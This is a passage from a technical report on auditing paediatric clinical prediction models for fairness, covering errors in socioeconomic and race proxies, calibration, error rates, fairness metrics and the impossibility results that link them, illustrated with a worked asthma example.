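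The first proxy for socioeconomic status was how the birth was paid for. Children counted as low status if Medicaid covered the birth or the family paid for it themselves, and as high status if private insurance covered it. The second proxy was a neighbourhood deprivation index that combines census-tract data on factors such as poverty, education, public assistance and vacant housing. An area counted as deprived if it scored at least 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cut-off marks the most deprived quarter of tracts, weighted by the number of children in each.

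Sensitivity and specificity here describe the stand-in, not a clinical model. Sensitivity is the share of low-status children it classifies as low-status, and specificity is the share of high-status children it classifies as high-status.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, all children | 91.6% | 60.1% |
| Insurance, Black children | 94.0% | 27.0% |
| Insurance, White children | 90.4% | 67.0% |
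| Neighbourhood, all children | 61.2% | 74.1% |
| Neighbourhood, Black children | 81.1% | 40.4% |
| Neighbourhood, White children | 53.7% | 81.0% |

Classifying children by insurance placed nearly all the low-status children in the low group, but it also placed many others there. At these rates, only about one in four children in that group had a parent without a high school diploma. The neighbourhood index missed almost four in ten low-status children.

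The errors also differed by race. Among children whose parent had finished high school, the neighbourhood index placed 60% of Black children and 19% of White children in the low group. Insurance placed 73% of Black children and 33% of White children in that group. Black children whose parent had studied beyond high school lived in areas with a median deprivation score of 0.44, the same as for White children whose parent had not finished high school.

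Makkad and colleagues conclude that both stand-ins overstate the deprivation of Black children. That is right if education is the true measure of deprivation. But a parent with a high school diploma and a low wage counts as high status under that measure, so a Medicaid record that puts the family in the low group counts as an error. Nearly 70% of children whose parent had stopped at high school were without private insurance, so much of the low specificity comes from where the researchers set the education cutoff. If Black parents earn less than White parents with the same schooling, some of the racial difference also reflects real differences in income. An auditor can rely on the finding that the measures disagree, more so for Black children, but cannot tell from this study how much of the disagreement is error.

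### How wrong groups change a gap

Suppose 100 higher-income and 100 lower-income children have an asthma attack, and a model flags 80 of the first group and 60 of the second. The true gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points. Now suppose the records put a quarter of each group in the wrong income group, and the model flags these misclassified children at the same rate as other children with their true income.

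| Recorded group | Correctly placed | Misplaced | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 75, of whom 60 flagged | 25, of whom 15 flagged | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Lower-income | 75, of whom 45 flagged | 25, of whom 20 flagged | 65 of 100 | 65% |

The gap has halved to 10 points although the model has not changed. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (*p* + *q* − 1),

where *p* is the share of children in the recorded lower-income group who belong there and *q* is the same share for the higher-income group. For sensitivity, only children who had the outcome count. Here *p* and *q* are both 0.75, so the multiplier is 0.5. With the errors that Moss and colleagues found for census-tract income, it would be about 0.24, and a 20-point gap would appear as 5 points. In the asthma clinic from the earlier sections, where the lower-income group had twice as many attacks, misplacing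 a quarter of each group would reduce the 10-point gap to less than 5.

Moss and colleagues saw a similar weakening in real data. Over seven years, the odds of dying for adults with above-median household income were 0.32 times those of other adults. When they used census tract income instead, the ratio was 0.78, closer to 1, which would mean no difference. Wrong grouping probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two ratios, because the analysis controlled only for county population, and older people tend to have both lower incomes and a higher risk of death.

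These errors always make a gap look smaller if they are unrelated to anything else that affects the model's performance. If both the errors and the model's performance differ by race, the errors can create a gap. In a hypothetical sample, 200 Black and 200 White children had an attack, and half of each group came from low-status families. The model catches 60% of attacks in Black children and 80% in White children, whatever their family's status. When children are grouped correctly, sensitivity is 70% in both status groups.

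Grouping the same children by neighbourhood puts 141 Black and 73 White children in the low-status group and 59 Black and 127 White children in the high-status group. With the error rates from Ohio, the model's sensitivity is 67% in the low-status group and 74% in the high-status group. The audit would show a seven-point socioeconomic gap, even though the model's sensitivity differs only between Black and White children.

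The same errors can hide a real gap or even reverse it. Suppose the model catches 85% of attacks in high-status Black children and 75% in low-status Black children, compared with 65% and 55% in White children. Within each race, the share of attacks caught is 10 percentage points lower for low-status children. If children were grouped by neighbourhood, it would appear 4 points higher for low-status children, because that group would then contain far more Black children, for whom this model works better.

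Comparing status groups separately within each race would restore the correct direction of the gap but understate its size, showing about 3 points among Black children and 4 among White children instead of 10.

### Recording race and ethnicity

Race and ethnicity records also contain errors, and someone else always answers for a young child. In the Ohio birth records, the birthing parent does. If a hospital's registration staff fill in the field by looking at the child, the record reflects how staff see the child, which may be useful for studying discrimination but is not the same as the family's own answer. A teenager's answer may differ from both. An auditor should find out who supplied the information and whether the practice changed during the years under study.

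The available categories also limit how children can be grouped. The Ohio study used five racial groups, none of them for children of mixed race. Ohio records Hispanic ethnicity separately, so a child can be both Black and Hispanic, and the auditor has to decide whether to treat Hispanic children as one group or several. The study's summary also combines "other" with "unknown" (2.9% of births in total), so families whose answer did not fit the form are counted with families who may never have been asked.

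Leaving out children whose ethnicity is missing can hide poor performance. The obesity model described earlier, for example, did worst for children of unknown race. Linked birth records or a call to the family can supply some of the missing data. Guessing a child's ethnicity from the neighbourhood would introduce the kind of error that Makkad and colleagues found for socioeconomic status.

Auditors may be tempted to merge ethnic groups with few children, but the results for the merged group then mostly reflect its largest member group. Robinson, Sahai and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Sociodemographic Factors on Access to and Outcomes*, cite figures showing that 11% of Asian, 16% of White, 17% of Black, 29% of mixed-race and 29.5% of Native American infants with heart defects had no insurance. Ohio has about 17 Asian births for every Native American one. At these rates, an auditor there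 who merged the two groups would find 12% of the infants uninsured. This is lower than the rate for White infants and would hide the fact that Native American infants were almost twice as likely as White infants to have no insurance.

When a group is too small for a reliable estimate, the auditor can still report how many children it contains, how many had the outcome and how many of those the model missed. If groups must be merged, the auditor should combine those with similar languages, insurance or access to care, rather than whichever groups are left over.

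### Cut-points and reference groups

An index with 100 ranks does not show where poverty begins, so the auditor has to choose a cut-point. The auditor must first decide whether to rank areas against the whole country or only the state. Noelke and colleagues point out that far fewer than 20% of Massachusetts tracts fall in the poorest fifth nationally, because the state has higher incomes than the US as a whole.

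*Beyond biological risk* (Kizilbash, Wi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between state and national rankings can matter. The researchers followed 137 children in Minnesota, also a wealthy state, who had received a kidney transplant. By the state ranking of the Child Opportunity Index, 66 lived in the lowest-opportunity quarter of areas, but only 23 of those were also in the lowest quarter nationally. After adjustment for other risk factors, children in the lowest national quarter lost their transplant at five times the rate of the rest. With the state ranking, the ratio was 1.7 and not statistically significant. The researchers think the state cut-off was too broad to identify severe deprivation.

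A national ranking suits questions about severe hardship and comparisons between hospitals in different states, but it can leave a local audit with very few children in its poorest group. A state ranking suits decisions about how to share a state's own resources.

The reference group also affects the size of the gap. Suppose that a model's sensitivity is 65% in the poorest quarter of children, 72% in the second, 76% in the third and 80% in the richest, with the same number of attacks in each. All of these comparisons are correct:

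| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Poorest quarter with richest quarter | 15 |
| Poorest quarter with the other three | 11 |
| Poorer half with richer half | 9.5 |
| Poorest quarter with all children | 8 |

The last gap is the smallest because the average includes the poorest children. Comparing the poorest and richest quarters shows the full range but ignores the middle half of the children. The simplest safeguard is to publish the result for every quarter, so that readers can make whichever comparison they need. For ethnicity, auditors often use the largest group as the reference because its estimate is the most stable. The model may work better for another group, and a table showing every group's figure avoids treating the largest group as the standard.

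### Choosing measures for an audit

The best measure depends on why the model might fail poorer children. If their records may be less complete because their parents cannot take time off for appointments, the auditor needs a household measure. This should be reported income if the clinic can collect it, and otherwise insurance or HOUSES. If the concern is polluted air or a lack of nearby pharmacies, the auditor needs an area measure. The Child Opportunity Index scores each of its domains separately, so an asthma audit could use its health and environment score. In an expensive city, the corrected ADI is safer than the published one. If the model itself uses a deprivation index as an input, the auditor should group the children by a different measure, because an error in the index would otherwise affect both the prediction and the grouping.

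Using a household measure and an area measure together can help locate the source of a problem. The auditor divides the children into four groups: poorer and richer families in poorer areas, and poorer and richer families in richer areas. If sensitivity is low for poorer families wherever they live, the cause probably lies in those families' access to care or in their records. If it is low for everyone in poorer areas, the local clinics or the hospitals that serve those areas are worth examining.

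The two kinds of measure will sometimes disagree. *Measuring disadvantage in the early years in the UK* covers 80 studies with new data on disadvantage and child health, and in 20 of them the evidence for a link varied with the indicator. In the Minnesota transplant study, the rate of transplant loss was 3.3 times as high in the lowest HOUSES quarter as in the rest, and 2.1 times as high in the most deprived ADI areas. Only the HOUSES result was statistically significant, but the ranges of uncertainty (1.4 to 7.6 and 0.8 to 5.5) overlap too much to show which measure is better. An auditor who tries several measures and reports only one could choose whether to report a gap. Auditors should therefore fix the main measure, its cut-point and the reference group before anyone sees the model's results, and publish the results for the second measure whatever they are.

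Auditors should use the family's address at the time of the prediction, because the family may have moved afterwards. They can also check the chosen measure by asking a random sample of families about their income. The sample should include enough families from each ethnic group to compare the measure's error rates between groups. If the sample is drawn from children who had the outcome, it gives the estimates of *p* and *q* that apply to sensitivity. When both are 0.75 and the errors are unrelated to ethnicity, an observed gap of 10 percentage points implies a true gap of about 20.

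## Measuring ranking, calibration and errors in each group

Once each child is assigned to a group, the auditor measures the model's performance separately in each group. A sensible order is ranking, then calibration, then errors at the threshold in use. Ranking and calibration do not depend on the threshold, and they often explain the errors.

Suppose the asthma clinic tests a second model on the same 2,000 children. This model estimates each child's risk of an attack at either 30% or 5%, and the clinic flags children at 15% or above. In the higher-income group, 200 children get an estimate of 30%, and 60 of them have an attack. The other 800 get 5%, and 40 of them have an attack, so both estimates match the observed rates in this group.

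The lower-income group has more children at high risk, with 600 at a true risk of 30% and 400 at 5%. But half of the 600 have incomplete records, so the model gives them an estimate of 5%. Their earlier attacks might be recorded in another hospital's system, for example. In total, 300 children have an estimate of 30%, of whom 90 have an attack, and 700 have an estimate of 5%, of whom 110 have an attack. Of those 110 attacks, 90 are in children with incomplete records.

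| | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had an attack (true positives) | 60 | 90 |
| Flagged, no attack (false positives) | 140 | 210 |
| Not flagged, had an attack (false negatives) | 40 | 110 |
| Not flagged, no attack (true negatives) | 760 | 590 |

### Ranking

To calculate AUROC, the auditor pairs each child who had an attack with each child in the same group who did not:

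AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The higher-income group has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. In 45,600 of them the child who had the attack has the higher estimate, and 38,800 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.72. The lower-income group has 160,000 pairs, of which 53,100 are correctly ranked and 83,800 are ties. Its AUROC is 0.59, not much better than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If a software fault divided every higher-income child's estimate by three, that group's AUROC would stay at 0.72, but all of its children would fall below the threshold and its sensitivity would drop from 60% to zero.

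A cross-group AUROC can reveal a shift of this kind. *FairPOT* (2025) uses the version Kallus and Zhou proposed in 2019, which is the probability that a person with the outcome in one group has a higher estimate than a person without it in the other. If two groups differed only in the software fault, the AUROC within each group would be 0.72. The cross-group AUROC would be 0.51 for attacks in the affected group and 0.94 for attacks in the other. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) derives a similar result for models that predict the time until an event. Raising one group's predicted risk improves the cross-group ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other, without changing the ranking within either group.

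The cross-group measure fails to detect the fault in the example with incomplete records. Its values there are 0.65 and 0.67, so an auditor who used it alone would conclude that the model works about equally well for both groups. The observed-to-expected ratio detects both faults and is easier to explain.

AUROC also depends on which children without the outcome are in a group. If the clinic added 900 higher-income children with very mild asthma, who all had an estimate of 1% and no attacks, the AUROC would rise from 0.72 to 0.86, but the model would still miss 40 of the 100 attacks.

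For this reason, the main fairness result for the paediatric sepsis models is hard to interpret. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, the researchers trained a logistic regression (AUROC 0.92) and a model built from decision trees (0.94) on 1,604,422 visits from January 2016 to February 2020, and tested both on visits from 2021 and 2022. The only difference they found between groups was a higher AUROC for children on Medicaid. The models may have better information about these children. But the AUROC would also be higher, without any benefit to children with sepsis, if families on Medicaid bring in more children with minor illnesses, who are easy to rank below a child with sepsis.

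AUROC also doesn't show how many sepsis cases the models predict or miss in each insurance group. If each group had half of the roughly 2,660 cases in the test, an overall sensitivity of 90% could mean 95% in one group and 85% in the other. The models would then miss about 67 children with sepsis in the first group and 200 in the second. False alarms could also differ between groups. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) reports one true case for every 45 to 68 evaluations, but this figure covers all children together.

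Missing oxygen readings deserve a separate check in each group. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids* points out that a model may treat a missing reading as a sign that a child has no trouble breathing. If staff in a crowded department also skipped the reading in sicker children, the model would underestimate those children's risk, much as the asthma model does when records are incomplete.

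### Calibration

The simplest calibration measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the sum of the estimates:

- Higher-income: 100 ÷ (200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05) = 100 ÷ 100 = 1.0
- Lower-income: 200 ÷ (300 × 0.30 + 700 × 0.05) = 200 ÷ 125 = 1.6

Lower-income children had 60% more attacks than the model predicted. A model can underestimate risk in this way even when it ranks patients extremely well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

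Estimates can be wrong even when the ratio is 1.0, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that gave every higher-income child an estimate of 10% would also have a ratio of 1.0, although it could not tell any of them apart.

The calibration intercept and slope describe the errors in more detail. Both use log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability. In each group the auditor fits two logistic regressions:

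- log odds of an attack = *a* + log odds of the estimate
- log odds of an attack = *c* + *b* × log odds of the estimate

The intercept, *a*, should be 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average. The slope, *b*, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together.

The higher-income group has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The lower-income group has an intercept of 0.65 and a slope of 0.40. The intercept of 0.65 means that the odds of an attack are about 1.9 times what the model predicts. In this group the high estimates are correct and only the low ones are wrong, but the auditor could not tell this from the intercept and slope. A slope this low usually means that the high estimates are too high and the low ones too low.

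A calibration curve makes it plain. For each level of estimated risk, the auditor plots the share of children who had the outcome:

| Estimate | Higher-income: had an attack | Lower-income: had an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Lower-income children with an estimate of 5% actually have an average risk just above the clinic's 15% threshold. Most real models give many different estimates, so the auditor either sorts the children into five or ten risk bands or fits a smooth curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends the curve as by far the most informative check of calibration and treats the ratio, intercept and slope as optional. It advises against relying on a significance test, because a small study can miss serious errors and a very large one can detect trivial ones.

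Even the calibration curve shows only the average risk among children with the same prediction. The 700 lower-income children with a predicted risk of 5% have an average true risk of 15.7%, but 300 of them have a true risk of 30% and the other 400 have a true risk of 5%. The curve also cannot reveal label bias, because it is calculated from the recorded outcomes, whether or not they are correct.

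Some audits replace these checks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower is better, and the model scores 0.080 for the higher-income group and 0.164 for the lower-income group. Most of this gap exists because attacks are more common in the lower-income group, whose score would still be 0.145 if every record were complete. A more useful comparison is with a model that gives every child their group's average risk, which would score 0.090 for the higher-income group and 0.160 for the lower-income group. The model's estimates for lower-income children are therefore slightly worse than giving each of them the group's average risk of 20%.

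Few fairness studies look at calibration. Of the 272 papers reviewed in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), 184 compared groups using performance measures such as accuracy or sensitivity, but only nine considered calibration.

### Errors at the threshold

The remaining measures come from the four counts in the first table:

| Measure | Formula | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|---|
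| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ all with an attack | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all without an attack | 140 ÷ 900 = 16% | 210 ÷ 800 = 26% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ all flagged | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives ÷ all not flagged | 760 ÷ 800 = 95% | 590 ÷ 700 = 84% |
| Share flagged | all flagged ÷ all children | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |

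The model misses more of the attacks in lower-income children and also wrongly flags more of those who have none. The positive predictive values are still identical, because they cover only flagged children, all of whom have a true risk of 30%. The children with incomplete records are all unflagged. An auditor who compared only positive predictive values would therefore find nothing wrong, and one who counted only flags might think that the model favoured lower-income families.

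The likelihood ratio helps to explain how the positive predictive values can match. It is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it gives the factor by which a flag raises the odds of the outcome. For the tree-based sepsis models, it ranged from 4.67 to 6.18. In the asthma example, it is 3.9 for higher-income children and only 1.7 for lower-income children. A flag raises the odds much less for lower-income children, but they start from a higher risk, so the positive predictive value is 30% in both groups.

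All of these figures apply to one threshold. Sensitivity would be 100% in both groups if the clinic lowered the threshold to 4%, because it would flag everyone, and zero in both if the clinic raised it to 35%, because it would flag nobody. Equal sensitivity is therefore of little use unless clinicians have chosen the threshold for a good reason and the auditor also reports the false positive rate. Sensitivity and the false positive rate also describe children whose outcome is already known, so a doctor with a newly flagged child needs the positive predictive value instead.

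### Named fairness criteria

Researchers have given names to many requirements that some measure be equal across groups. In the journal version of their review, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, identified 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. More than half of the metrics (33) depend on a threshold. An auditor will most often meet the following criteria:

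| Criterion | What must be equal | Asthma example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | Not met (20% and 30%) |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | Not met (60% and 45%) |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Not met |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | Met (30% in both) |
| Equal calibration | Observed risk at each estimate | Not met |

These definitions broadly follow *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025). Other writers use similar names for different criteria. Chakradeo and colleagues define "predictive rate parity" as equal positive and equal negative predictive values. The asthma model does not meet their definition, because 16% of the lower-income children it does not flag have an attack, compared with 5% in the other group. A report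 should therefore give the measure as well as the name of the criterion.

Demographic parity is the only criterion in the table that does not use the recorded outcome, so it is useful when the auditor suspects label bias, as with medical costs in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. But it is a poor target when the groups differ in true risk. If every record in the example were complete, a correct model would flag 60% of lower-income children and 20% of higher-income children, and forcing those shares to match would deny reviews to children who need them. An auditor should not expect a model to meet every criterion, because several conflict when prevalence differs between groups.

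### Differences and ratios

An auditor can express a gap as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice can change the audit's conclusion. In the example, sensitivity is 45% in the lower-income group and 60% in the other, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 0.75. The shares of attacks missed (55% and 40%) also differ by 15 points, but their ratio is 1.38.

The ratio of sensitivities and the ratio of miss rates differ more when sensitivity is high. In the Portuguese dental study, Lavado and colleagues counted any ratio of sensitivities from 0.80 to 1.25 as fair. Sensitivities of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 0.83 and would pass, but the model would miss 10% of cases in one group and 25% in the other, a ratio of 2.5. The difference is 15 percentage points whether the auditor compares sensitivities or miss rates. It is clearest to report each group's figure, then the difference,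 and to add a ratio only alongside both figures.

Ratios of AUROCs are especially misleading because a model that ranks at random scores 0.5, not 0. The asthma model's AUROC is 0.09 above chance in lower-income children and 0.22 above chance in the other group. Its advantage over chance is therefore less than half as large in lower-income children, yet the ratio of the two AUROCs is 0.82. Equal differences in AUROC are not always equally important either. Matos and colleagues warn that a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

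Some audits combine two error rates in one score. The equalised-odds difference is usually the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate:

equalised-odds difference = max(|sensitivity gap|, |false positive rate gap|)

In the example the gaps are 15 and 11 points, so the score is 15. That number alone doesn't show whether the larger gap is in missed attacks or false alarms. Another score, the average odds difference, is the mean of the two signed gaps. Sensitivity is 15 points lower in the lower-income group and the false positive rate is 11 points higher, so the average is about −2 points. A fair model would score zero, and this model scores close to that even though it does worse for lower-income children on both measures.

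### What a gap reveals about the model

Some gaps would remain even if the model had perfect records. The table compares the lower-income group's actual results with those it would have if all 600 high-risk children received the correct estimate of 30%:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income, actual records | Lower-income, complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
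| Sensitivity | 60% | 45% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 26% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With complete records, every estimate would be correct, but sensitivity would be 30 points higher in the lower-income group and the false positive rate would be more than three times as high. These gaps would arise only because a larger share of lower-income children are at high risk. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that even the best possible model usually performs differently in groups whose patients differ.

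Conversely, incomplete records can reduce a model's sensitivity in one group by more than a comparison between groups shows, and this matters more for the clinic. Sensitivity was 15 points lower in lower-income children than in higher-income children, but incomplete records had reduced it by 45 points, from 90% to 45%. If the records had been a little better, the two groups could have had equal sensitivity while the model still missed many lower-income children because of gaps in their records.

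Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a comparison that weights the groups to make them alike in some respect. Here the auditor could match the mix of estimates. In the higher-income group, 20% of children have an estimate of 30%. To match this, the auditor gives each of the 300 lower-income children with an estimate of 30% a weight of two-thirds, for a total of 200, and each of the 700 with an estimate of 5% a weight of eight-sevenths, for a total of 800. The weighted group has 60 attacks among flagged children and about 126 among the rest, so its sensitivity is 32%, compared with 60% in the higher-income group. With complete records, the same method would give a sensitivity of 60% in both groups, so the gap that remains after weighting comes from wrong estimates rather than the mix of risks.

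This method works only if the clinic's data represent the children it serves. If lower-income children enter the records only when they are very ill, or if their attacks go unrecorded, weighting by estimated risk will not correct the comparison.

### How much the choice of metric matters

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared several metrics on 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases. They gave the patients 15 social and demographic characteristics, such as insurance, income and education, and withheld these from the models. They then distorted some clinical inputs for the disadvantaged group without changing anyone's true risk. Because they introduced the distortion themselves, they knew what a good audit should find.

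For diabetes, the largest AUROC gap between insurance groups was 0.10, while the largest equalised-odds difference was 0.55. Between the sexes, where Roy and colleagues had introduced no distortion, the two gaps were 0.02 and 0.03. Averaged over all 16 diseases, the equalised-odds difference by insurance was 0.51. Roy and colleagues explain that estimates that are wrong at the threshold for one group affect error rates more than ranking. An audit that used only AUROC would have found a modest gap between insurance groups, even though the models made very different errors for them.

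The size of this contrast depends on the fault they chose. Shifting a whole group's estimates in one direction can change who reaches the threshold without much effect on the order within the group. In the asthma example, the incomplete records affect only some lower-income children and also disturb the order, so the AUROC gap (0.13) is almost as large as the equalised-odds difference (0.15). The equalised-odds figures are also the larger of two gaps, taken between the most different pair of insurance groups, so they are more likely to be large by chance. The simulation is good evidence that a small AUROC gap can accompany a large gap in errors, but not that real hospitals have gaps of this size.

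Calibration summaries also varied. Roy and colleagues divided the estimates into ten ranges and averaged the errors, weighting each range by its number of patients. This average error was about 0.07 across groups, but the error in the worst range averaged 0.34. Some of that difference is probably noise, since half of the groups had around 300 patients or fewer across the ten ranges. Still, the difference is a reason to check the calibration curve, particularly near the threshold, before accepting a low average.

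They also match metrics to decisions. For a model used to decide who gets extra help after leaving hospital, they prioritise the share of cases missed in each group. For sepsis alerts, they use the same measure but hold the alarm rate fixed, because staff who receive too many alarms begin to ignore them. For estimates of the risk of death in intensive care, they choose calibration. Doctors use these estimates in conversations with families, so an estimate that is too high for one group can do harm even if the model ranks patients well.

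Matos and colleagues graded the 63 metrics in their review. Their advice on the most common ones is as follows:

| Comparison between groups | Advice |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended if paired with a measure of calibration |
| Calibration summaries, such as average error | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Use with caution, and report them together |
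| Positive and negative predictive values | Use with caution, and report them together |
| Share flagged | Use with caution, and only if the groups have the same risk |
| Equalised odds as a single score | Inadvisable |
| Accuracy | Inadvisable |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Inadvisable |
| Net benefit, which weighs true against false positives | Recommended if there is a clear clinical reason |

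They object to equalised odds because it combines the two error rates, but they still accept the separate rates as useful description. The example supports their advice on accuracy, the share of children whom the model classifies correctly. The asthma model's accuracy is 82% in the higher-income group and 68% in the lower-income group. A model that flagged nobody would be useless, but it would appear more accurate, at 90% and 80%, and fairer, because the gap between the groups would shrink from 14 percentage points to 10.

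The precision–recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under it is unsuitable for comparing groups because it depends on prevalence. A model that assigned its estimates at random would have an area of about 0.10 for higher-income children and 0.20 for lower-income children, so it would seem to work twice as well for the group with more attacks.

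These grades rest on the reviewers' judgement, not on simulations or tests in hospitals, and they do not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Matos and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality above all else. If the asthma clinic required a sensitivity of at least 60%, the model would not meet the requirement for lower-income children. Requiring only equal sensitivity would be easier to satisfy, because the clinic could achieve it by missing more attacks in higher-income children.

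## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Once the asthma clinic has filled in the missing records, the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its error rates are further apart than before:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 30% (flagged) | 200 children, 60 attacks | 600 children, 180 attacks |
| Estimate of 5% (not flagged) | 800 children, 40 attacks | 400 children, 20 attacks |
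| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 52.5% |

This model would pass an audit that required calibration but fail one that required equal error rates. The clinic could not pass both audits by switching to a different algorithm, unless the new one predicted attacks perfectly.

### One equation for three measures

The reason is arithmetic. In a group of *N* children with prevalence *p*, the model produces

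- sensitivity × *p* × *N* true positives, and
- false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *N* false positives.

Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At a PPV of 30%, that is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying the true positives by this ratio gives the false positives, and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *N* leaves

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

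The false positive rate is 0.111 × 2.33 × 0.60 = 15.6% for the higher-income group and 0.25 × 2.33 × 0.90 = 52.5% for the lower-income group. Equal PPVs make the middle term the same in both groups. If the sensitivities were also equal, the groups would differ only in the first term, the odds of an attack, which are 2.25 times as high in the lower-income group. That group's false positive rate would then also be 2.25 times as high.

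*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the White defendants (figures reproduced in *Fairness in machine learning*, Long, 2020). The program's makers replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either group. Both sides' figures were correct, because the rearrest rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, and with equal PPVs the error rates could not also be equal.

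Chouldechova's result applies to one threshold at a time. If two groups have different prevalence and the same PPV at a threshold, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity there. The one exception is when every flag is correct, because the term (1 − PPV) in the equation is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups. For example, a blood test that was positive only in children with a disease, and detected half of them in each group, would have the same PPV, false positive rate and sensitivity in both groups.

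The result concerns PPV, which is not quite the same as calibration. The asthma model has equal PPVs because all the flagged children have the same estimated risk. If some of the flagged lower-income children had a risk of 60% and the model estimated it correctly, calibration would still be perfect, but that group's PPV would be higher.

Chouldechova lists three ways out, each of which gives up one of the measures. The asthma clinic could follow any of them by choosing at random among children with the same estimate:

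| Equal in both groups | Sensitivity (higher-, lower-income) | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV only (one threshold) | 60%, 90% | 16%, 53% | 30%, 30% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 60%, 27% | 16%, 16% | 30%, 30% |
| PPV and sensitivity | 60%, 60% | 16%, 35% | 30%, 30% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 73%, 73% | 42%, 42% | 16%, 30% |

In the second row, about 422 lower-income children with a 30% risk get no review, compared with about 200 in the third and 115 in the fourth. In the fourth row, the clinic also reviews about 255 higher-income children whose risk is only 5%.

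The clinic could instead raise sensitivity in the higher-income group to 90%, to avoid taking reviews away from anyone. It would have to flag 600 more children, each with a 5% risk, to find 30 more attacks. The group's false positive rate would rise to 79% (710 of 900), and its PPV would fall to 11%.

### The conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the estimates themselves. They considered three conditions:

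1. Calibration within groups: among the children in each group with a given estimate, the share who have the outcome equals that estimate.
2. Balance for the positive class: children who have the outcome get the same average estimate in each group.
3. Balance for the negative class: children who do not have the outcome get the same average estimate in each group.

The repaired asthma model meets only the first condition, calibration. Among children who have an attack, the average estimated risk is 20% in the higher-income group and 27.5% in the lower-income group. Among children who don't have one, the averages are 8.9% and 18.1%.

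The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the estimates add up to the number of attacks. Let *y* be the average estimate for children who have an attack and *x* the average for those who do not. If both kinds of balance hold, *x* and *y* are the same in the two groups, so

- higher-income: 900*x* + 100*y* = 100
- lower-income: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the estimate is 0% for every child who stays well and 100% for every child who has an attack. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or if prevalence is equal, which makes the two equations the same. The theorem applies to any method of producing estimates, including a doctor's judgement, and it holds even if the developer knows the true risk for every combination of recorded characteristics.

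When prevalence is equal across groups, a model can meet all three conditions, but a useful model will not necessarily do so. The paper gives the example of a model that assigns every child the average risk, which meets all three conditions but does not distinguish higher-risk children from lower-risk ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on the conflict. They consider a model that is calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. They add up its miscalibration between groups and its two kinds of imbalance, giving more weight to outcomes and estimates that are common in both groups. The total always equals

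mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

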